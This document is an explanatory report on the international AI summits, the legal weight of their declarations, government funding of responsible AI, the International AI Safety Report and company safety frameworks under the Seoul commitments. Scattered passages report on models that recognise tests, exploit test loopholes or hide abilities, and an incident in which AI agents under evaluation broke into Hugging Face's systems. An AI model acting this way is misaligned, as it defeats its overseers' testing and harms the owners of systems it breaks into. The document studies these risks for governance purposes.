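# International AI safety summits and government funding of responsible AI

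## What the summits are and how governments pay for research

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. Over the same years several governments have set up programmes that pay researchers to make AI systems safer, fairer or more reliable.

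The summits and government research funding overlap. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders supported one another's efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes" and similar bodies. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The leaders attached no sum of money to that support, so the amounts have to be found in national budgets.

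### The summit series

| Place | Dates | Host's theme | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Safety, especially at the frontier of AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, South Korea | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration |
| Paris, France | 10–11 February 2025 | Action; inclusive and sustainable AI | Paris Statement |
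| New Delhi, India | 16–20 February 2026 | Impact; "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet |

The series has no founding charter. A week before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues described it in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) as "an improvised sequence of summits" that needed a more formal structure. Hosting has also been improvised. Britain co-hosted the Seoul meeting with South Korea (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit with Switzerland before hosting in 2028 (SceneNow, *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition*, 2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the Geneva dates and theme.

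Governments issued the Paris Statement at the February 2025 summit. The Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, is a separate text from outside the summit series. It dates from 9 November 2026, and nine governments and nine companies signed it.

### What a signature commits a government to

A treaty binds the states that join it. The usual definition, from the United Nations' 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A text's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Department of Justice Canada counts any such agreement as a treaty "whatever its particular designation", and judges have taken the same view.

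Mathias Forteau, a special rapporteur of the International Law Commission (the UN's expert body on the development of international law), reviews the court cases in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025). In a border dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria, the International Court of Justice held in 2002 that a two-country declaration tracing a boundary was binding on Nigeria. In 2018, in a case where Bolivia tried to make Chile negotiate over access to the Pacific, the same court called some past remarks "politically significant" but found that they created no legal obligation. Forteau proposes that a text should count as non-binding only if it creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding legal effect, because one international obligation is enough to make a text a treaty. The Commission has not adopted this proposal.

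Drafters therefore choose their words carefully. Nineteen delegations at the UN objected even to Forteau's phrase "non-legally binding agreement", mostly because their officials avoid the word "agreement" in any document they do not want a court to read as a treaty.

Summit declarations are non-binding. InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, defines a declaration as a formal statement of aspirations issued by a meeting. It may carry political or moral force. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes texts of this kind as political commitments that create no legal rights or duties and therefore skip the country's treaty-making process. The British government does not have to notify Parliament of them, although the UK Parliament's guide to procedure warns that they can include financial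 commitments. A minister can thus promise money abroad before any legislature has reviewed the promise, and the legislature can still refuse to provide the money.

The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) lists the Paris Statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. All the member states had approved the statement by 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

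A voluntary commitment is a published promise by a company or state that no court or regulator enforces. At the summits, the phrase has mostly meant promises by AI companies about how they will test and release their models. Governments used it that way in the Paris Statement when they referred to the pledges from Bletchley and Seoul (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). A company that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation or prompt a new law, but it does not pay a fine. By contrast, the European Union's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

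The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has also drawn up a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but progress has been slow. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. A state normally becomes bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed one ratification, by the EU, and no date of entry into force. Britain and the United States had signed more than two years earlier.

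The convention also lets its members choose how to apply it to private companies. The EU and Norway declared that they would apply its main principles to companies directly, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". So legal force is a poor guide to how much a text changes in the short run. Governments can start acting on a non-binding declaration the day they issue it, if they want to.

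### Responsible AI, AI safety and frontier AI

Responsible AI is research and practice meant to make AI systems fair, accountable, reliable and suited to the people they affect. AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse and loss of human control. Funders use "responsible AI" as the broader term and sometimes include safety in it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also includes certain narrow systems with harmful capabilities. This threshold rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier during the Bletchley meeting is far behind it now.

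The same signatories discussed everyday harms and frontier risks in separate paragraphs. They listed fairness, accountability, bias and privacy as everyday concerns in areas such as housing, employment and justice. The frontier risks were deliberate misuse and systems that escape human control, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the main worries. But their opening call for safe AI that is also "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" mixes the terms used for both.

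The distinction affects funding because the two kinds of work need different people and equipment. Suppose a bank's loan model rejects applicants from one district more often than applicants elsewhere with the same income and repayment record, because it learned from the decisions of loan officers who did the same. A researcher studying this needs the bank's records, some knowledge of statistics, a grasp of discrimination law and time with the people the bank turned down. The model may be small and quite old-fashioned.

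A different case is a general-purpose model that helps an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's network and write the code to exploit it. A researcher studying this risk needs access to the model, preferably before the company releases it and with its safeguards off. She also needs security engineers, a realistic network to attack and a lot of computing power, and few teams could do both this work and the work in the previous example.

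A research council might invite universities to bid for money under the heading "responsible AI" and have a panel of lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists pick the winners. The loan project would fit this call well, but nobody might propose the hospital project, since no university team has the model. A government laboratory that recruits security engineers to test frontier models would have the opposite gap, with nobody studying loans. Some research serves both purposes, such as methods for checking whether a model behaves in use as it did in tests. But a country can spend a large total on responsible AI and leave frontier risks almost unfunded, so comparing that total with another country's spending on AI safety is not very informative.

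### From announcement to outturn

Public research money usually starts as a figure that a minister announces at a budget or, increasingly, at a summit. Where governments plan several years ahead, the finance ministry sets a multi-year settlement for each department. The department then gives each of its agencies an allocation, which is the amount it plans for that agency to have in a given year. The agency awards part of this by competition. It publishes a call, researchers send in proposals, reviewers score them, and the best receive grants that run for several years. The outturn, which is what the agency actually spent that year, comes last and gets the least publicity.

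At the 2025 Spending Review, the British government announced £86 billion for public research and development over the four financial years from 2026–27. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a budget of £58.5 billion for the period, of which it allocated £38.6 billion to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. These figures cover much of the same money, so adding them would give £183 billion, more than twice the real amount.

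UKRI plans to spend £1.58 billion of its own share, about 4 per cent, on AI as one of the government's favoured growth sectors. Its two budget lines for AI add up to £244 million in the first year and £524 million in the fourth. Some of this money pays for work that UKRI carries out on the department's behalf, so it could be counted twice by mistake.

UKRI distributes much of its budget for curiosity-driven research without competition for projects. It has set aside £8.9 billion for "quality-related" funding, which goes to English universities as block grants, and £3.3 billion for projects that researchers propose themselves.

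UKRI warns that its budgets are a guide and "may not reconcile directly with future outturn", because it will shift money during the period. It also warns that the new allocations can't be compared directly with earlier ones because it has thoroughly reorganised its categories, which makes it hard to tell whether a given field has gained or lost money. UKRI aims to attract an average of at least £3 of private investment for every £1 of public investment, so a headline figure that includes the private money it hopes for can be four times what the taxpayer puts in.

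In a hypothetical case, a finance minister announces 100 million for responsible AI over five years. Two months later, the science minister presents the same money at a summit as "a new 100 million programme". The following spring, the research council announces it again when it opens its call for proposals. Anyone adding up the press releases would count 300 million, but researchers would receive at most 100 million.

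A minister can truthfully promise 100 million over five years even if the government ends up spending much less. If the yearly allocations are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 million, the average is 20 million, but only 5 million is available in the first year. Ten universities sharing that equally would get half a million each, enough for a handful of researchers. If the council signs its first grants nine months late, it may spend just 2 million of the 5. If a new government closes the programme after the second year, total spending cannot exceed 15 million.

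### Four ways of spending the money

The most familiar route is a grant to a university through a research council, a public body that funds research in a broad field and normally leaves the choice of projects to expert reviewers. This spreads money over many teams and keeps ministers at some distance from the results. But it is slow, because a call for proposals, a review and a round of hiring can easily take a year, and the frontier models will have changed by then. A grant alone also does not get a researcher inside an AI company.

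A government can instead hire researchers and run its own laboratory. Its staff can sign confidentiality agreements with companies, handle secret intelligence about attackers and start testing a model the week it arrives. The money is also easier to trace because one body holds a single budget. However, the laboratory depends on ministers, who can change its mission or name, and outsiders can check only the findings it publishes.

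Some governments fund research as part of a larger industrial programme, set up to build computing centres, train workers or help companies grow. The research can then benefit from the programme's strong political backing, but spending on it may not be reported separately. UKRI's sector budgets, for example, list AI alongside quantum technologies and life sciences but give no separate figure for safety or responsible AI. The officials who run these industrial programmes will mostly have to answer for growth, which probably affects which projects they favour.

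The remaining route is an international fund, in which several governments, sometimes with companies and foundations, pay into one body that spends on behalf of them all. This suits things that many countries could use but none wants to buy alone, such as a shared dataset or an open tool for auditing models. However, each government has to get its contribution through a national budget first, and a government that pays nothing may still benefit. The platform for public-interest AI that its founding members launched at the Paris summit is a fund of this type. Italy voted with the rest of the EU to endorse the Paris Statement, but said in a note that the Council of the European Union attached to the record that it would decide later whether to join the platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

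## Bletchley Park, 2023: a shared statement of risk and a scientific report

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. ChatGPT had been public for six months, and a week earlier hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Sunak wanted Britain to take the lead on AI safety. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the official purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The government held the summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War.

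### The guest list

The invitation to China caused a row in Sunak's party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him shortly before the summit asking him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak had already defended the invitation in a speech, saying that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

Both positions had merit. Models trained in China can cause accidents or help attackers in other countries, so a safety agreement without China would cover only part of the problem. But people who test models for dangerous abilities also learn how to misuse them, and few Western officials would want to share that knowledge with Beijing. China joined the general declaration on the first day but took no part in the testing agreement that a smaller group reached on the second.

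Critics also complained about who had been left out. In an open letter on the eve of the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individual campaigners called it a closed-door event, dominated by large technology companies, that shut out the workers and communities AI already affected. Ministers told the UK Parliament on 9 November that they had gathered feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" beforehand. The organisers described the talks as broad and inclusive, and the UK government's notes on the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), list civil society and academia among the participants.

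This answers only part of the complaint. A group that the government consulted in September did not have a seat in November, and consulting British groups did little for people in the other countries whose governments signed.

### What the declaration contains

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration, which both the United States and China signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories said the risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict. They considered it urgent to learn more because AI was changing fast and investment was speeding up.

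The signatories planned to identify the risks they all worried about and build a common scientific understanding of them, which they would update as models improved. Each government would write its own policies, which could include more openness from AI developers, tools for safety testing, and "relevant public sector capability and scientific research". That last phrase, which includes no figure, is the closest the declaration comes to promising public money. The signatories also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

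The signatories said that developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. They encouraged, but did not require, these developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

The declaration does not set a capability level at which developers should stop, set deadlines for any of the work or create a body to check progress. It also does not mention military AI, job losses, AI's electricity use or whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. On frontier risks, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each of them to judge when action is appropriate. Some governments would probably have refused to sign firmer wording.

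Critics also objected that the summit gave too much attention to speculative disasters and too little to harm AI was already doing. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the day the declaration came out. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that cuts an elderly man off his health plan is not an existential threat to him.

The organisers could point to the declaration, in which the signatories called fairness, bias, privacy and similar concerns "critically important". However, its two-part agenda covers only frontier risks, and the signatories welcomed the work others were doing on everyday harms. So the critics were right about where the effort would go, although calling frontier risks distant proved a poor forecast.

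### Testing models before release

On 2 November a smaller group reached a separate understanding about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Eighteen of the countries behind the declaration are not on the list, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Ten companies or company divisions took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI.

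The participants accepted that the risks of frontier models should be assessed before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders did some of the assessment. Each government would be responsible for the models developed in its own country. It would work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and would plan to share results with countries where a model was going to be used, if it could do so safely. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capability. Britain's contribution was its new AI Safety Institute, which aimed to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

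The UK government described this to the press as a move away from letting companies alone judge whether their models were safe. That was fair as a statement of intent. But the companies did not promise access to any particular model, by any date or at any level, and they still decided whether to release their models. A company could have refused every request for access without breaching the wording.

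Some testing followed in late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly examined an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. By 2026 the American government had become more forceful. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. Officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their hacking ability.

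These episodes come closer to government scrutiny before release than anything the companies agreed to in 2023. Practice has also moved far from the Bletchley plan, in which governments would compare methods and share results. In these episodes, one government acted on its own security concerns, and countries without a frontier developer had no comparable means of influence.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

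The summit's most durable product is a scientific report. The UK government announced in *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that the countries present had agreed to support it. The listed supporters include Mexico, which is not on the list for the declaration. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, to chair the work. His brief was to summarise existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, without doing new experiments or recommending policies.

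The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules three months later. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each participating country nominates one member of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

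Ireland's panel member used this right almost at once. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, includes the member's objection that its tone was too negative.

The British institute, known as the UK AISI, named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration for this approach. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which takes days of negotiation and leaves them little room to disown the result. But no government can block a sentence in Bengio's report, which lets its writers work faster and more bluntly but also makes the report easier for governments to disown.

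Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which names no American nominee. A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the January 2025 edition, and the UK government's membership list still included a lawyer from the same department in July 2025. China remained on the panel for the 2026 edition.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content. It would have been safer to claim only that they had no control over it. Many panel members are officials, including an adviser at the EU's AI Office and the chief scientific adviser of the British department responsible for AI. Japan nominated a senior executive of Sony. Staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the 2026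 edition. All of them could comment, but the writers were free to ignore their comments.

Britain's institute hosts the secretariat, with help from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The British government agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term home for it. The February 2026 edition, still the latest full one three years after Bletchley, came from the same two institutes.

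### What changed between editions

Bengio led 96 experts on the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025. It covered risks from general-purpose AI ranging from bioweapons and hacking to bias, copyright and pollution. After the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those of earlier models in programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since his team wrote the risk assessments.

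In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep up with AI's progress. They had begun to issue shorter updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and a second covered risk management.

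*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The new edition still covers several harms that people already suffer, such as fraud and fake sexual images, as well as early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations, though the critics of 2023 might have seen the narrower scope as proof of their point.

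The assessment of biological weapons risk became more serious between the two editions. In January 2025, Bengio reported that one company had raised its risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". A year later, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Failing to rule this out is weaker evidence than showing that a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues noted that it was still hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would hinder an attacker.

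The assessment of loss of control changed more subtly. Both editions define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and in both the experts concluded that existing systems were not capable of causing it. However, the 2026 edition adds a warning about the tests behind such conclusions. It had become more common for models to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. This also weakens the Bletchley plan for governments to test models before release, because they learn less if a model behaves differently afterwards.

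The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the break-in as a case in which three conditions for loss of control occurred together in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

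The UN panel defines loss of control more loosely than Bengio's report does. Its definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they could regain control later. People stopped the Hugging Face incident, so it does not meet the stricter definition in Bengio's report. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents.

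Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. The UN General Assembly set it up in August 2025 with 40 members, and it published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from economics to child safety (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had recommended roughly this division of labour, with a broad UN report produced over several years and a separate yearly report on advanced AI that could be faster and more technically detailed. The UN panel has moved faster than Carnegie assumed. It released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, within months of the event.

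### Whether governments use it

Governments have distributed the report. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent the 2025 edition to the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) introduces the report to Australian readers and names the country's contributors. Panel members agreed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the British government published the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. India's technology minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition ahead of the summit in New Delhi.

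None of this shows that a finding changed any decision by a minister or research funder. Kyle, for example, opened his letter with the government's plan to speed up economic growth through AI and then enclosed the report.

Research planning provides slightly better evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which recommends problems for researchers to work on, quotes the report as the state of expert opinion on loss of control. Bengio helped write that document too, so the quotation is weak evidence that the report's influence extends beyond his own circle.

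The report is meant only to help with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that do not work, while one that waits for firm proof may leave the public exposed. A summary of the evidence can inform that choice, but the choice still depends on what a government wants. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, credits the report with building scientific and political consensus, and also describes a sharp turn in Britain's own AI policy. Britain nevertheless continued to supply the secretariat.

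## Seoul, 2024: company commitments and a network of institutes

At the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set levels of danger at which a developer should stop, and to publish them before the next summit in Paris. The Bletchley Declaration, six months earlier, had set no such levels. Governments also agreed at Seoul to link their new AI safety institutes in a network.

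### The eight clauses

Britain and South Korea announced the companies' promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on the first day of the summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's archive of AI policies, lists the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, have not signed.

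The first four clauses deal with the risks of particular models. Each company promised to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (clause I). It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, monitor how close its models came to them, and explain with examples how it had chosen them (II). It would also describe how it planned to keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting the weights of unreleased models (III). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's controls.

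Clause IV, the strictest, requires a company to set out in advance what it will do if a model's risks reach a threshold. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Under the other clauses, the company will keep improving its methods (V), assign people and resources to the work (VI), publish how it is carrying out its commitments (VII) and explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved (VIII). It may withhold details that would increase the risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

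Clause II lets each company pick its own threshold, so a company that picks a very high one can honour clause IV for years without delaying anything. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not name an assessor. They could also change their approach as the science developed, as long as they gave their reasons publicly.

Some observers had doubts from the start. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from the previous month that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the early access to models expected after Bletchley. The British government replied that the new commitments were "a historic first".

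### How one company's framework answers the clauses

Company frameworks rely heavily on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which the company takes a stated step if a model reaches a stated capability. In 2026, a model reached the highest level in one such framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, before the Seoul summit, and issued the second version in April 2025.

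OpenAI tracks three areas in which AI could cause "severe harm": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, while one at the Critical level would create an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, a model can count as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It can count as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

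| Clause | OpenAI's answer | What it leaves to its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risk across the life cycle | Tests every frontier model before release, and major new agents even if only staff will use them | Tests a model during development if its own forecasts point to severe risk |
| II. Set thresholds | Describes High and Critical levels in each area | Weighs test scores together with other evidence to decide whether a model has reached a level |
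| III. Plan safeguards | Writes a report on the safeguards for a release and how well they work | Offers its list of safeguards as examples only |
| IV. Stop if the risk stays too high | Holds back a High model until safeguards are sufficient; halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate ones | Decides what is sufficient, and may lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones |
| V. Keep improving | Studies five further dangers, such as models that hide their abilities in tests | Decides later how some of these should affect its releases |
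| VI. Assign responsibility | Has an internal Safety Advisory Group review tests and safeguards, with oversight from a board committee | Lets company leaders reject the group's advice |
| VII. Be open | Publishes test results and its reasoning for major releases | May redact or summarise them |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Uses outside testers "when available and feasible" | Chooses which releases need them |

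OpenAI's halt at the Critical level lasts "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The company writes that standard, so it also controls when the halt ends.

The provision about rivals is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI signed in Seoul, because clause IV is about thresholds that a company defines in advance and makes no exception for what competitors do. Under the provision, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. There is a reasonable argument for the provision, since OpenAI's restraint protects fewer people once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere.

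### Astra, the first model at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

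On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 per cent.

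OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, the company released Astra with stronger protections against harmful hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The framework influenced OpenAI, which stopped some of its training and told the public why, even though it was in a close commercial race. It did not halt all development of Astra. Whether its 2025 text required a full halt depends on how quickly OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, which is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but on 18 August it was still planning the revision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the British institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for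 deception, but under the framework the release was a decision for OpenAI's own leaders.

The Hugging Face break-in earlier that summer, which did not involve Astra, exposed a gap under clause I. OpenAI was still testing the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. If a company adds precautions only after its tests reveal a danger, it has little protection during the tests.

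### How many companies published a framework

Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). More companies rushed to publish before the Paris deadline of February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a running list of published policies called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, the list included at least eleven companies, ten of them among the original sixteen signatories. METR lists a company if it has published a policy, and warns that this does not mean it endorses the policy's substance.

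The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had kept every part of the promise, and announced on 19 February 2025 that most had not. It faulted Meta and xAI, among others, though both are on METR's list. The two results are compatible because well over half of the signatories had published something by about the deadline, but fewer than half had done everything they had promised.

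By December 2025, the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and METR listed twelve of them as having published a qualifying safety policy. Six had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, so METR listed both separately. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts twelve, and reports that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not fulfilled the commitment.

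The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides later evidence on seven of the signatories. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai still had not. The total in late 2026 is therefore probably still about twelve of twenty, unless one of the six companies that lacked a framework and were not in the index has since published one.

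Z.ai, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, had also signed safety commitments drawn up by a research institute under China's industry ministry. These partly overlap with the Seoul commitments, for example on testing for misuse, but none of the three companies has published its own safety framework.

### What the frameworks are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve documents on 65 criteria. The researchers, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

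These marks are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from. The standard comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the study. The researchers scored only what companies wrote down, so a company that does more than it promises gets no credit for the extra work.

A hypothetical company that matched the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent. Real companies had already made each of these commitments, so it is hard to dismiss them as impractical. The gap between the hypothetical company's score and the median is widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

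Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, a central part of clause II. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, which makes clause IV very hard to enforce, even through bad publicity.

Seven outside experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026. For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B-minus, OpenAI a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-minus and xAI a D. Z.ai had no framework but received a D-minus, largely because of Chinese regulation, and Mistral failed. According to the institute's index, the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. SaferAI had found much the same faults the year before.

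AI companies had a similar record on earlier voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that they did best on marking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights. The Seoul text also includes securing model weights.

### Looser promises and new laws

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026.

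A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify, a condition that Clause IV does not include.

Other revisions are harder to classify. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research. It published its reasons, and the Seoul text allows revisions explained in this way. Stelling and colleagues found other cases in which companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Some revisions strengthened commitments, as when Google DeepMind broadened its framework's coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company.

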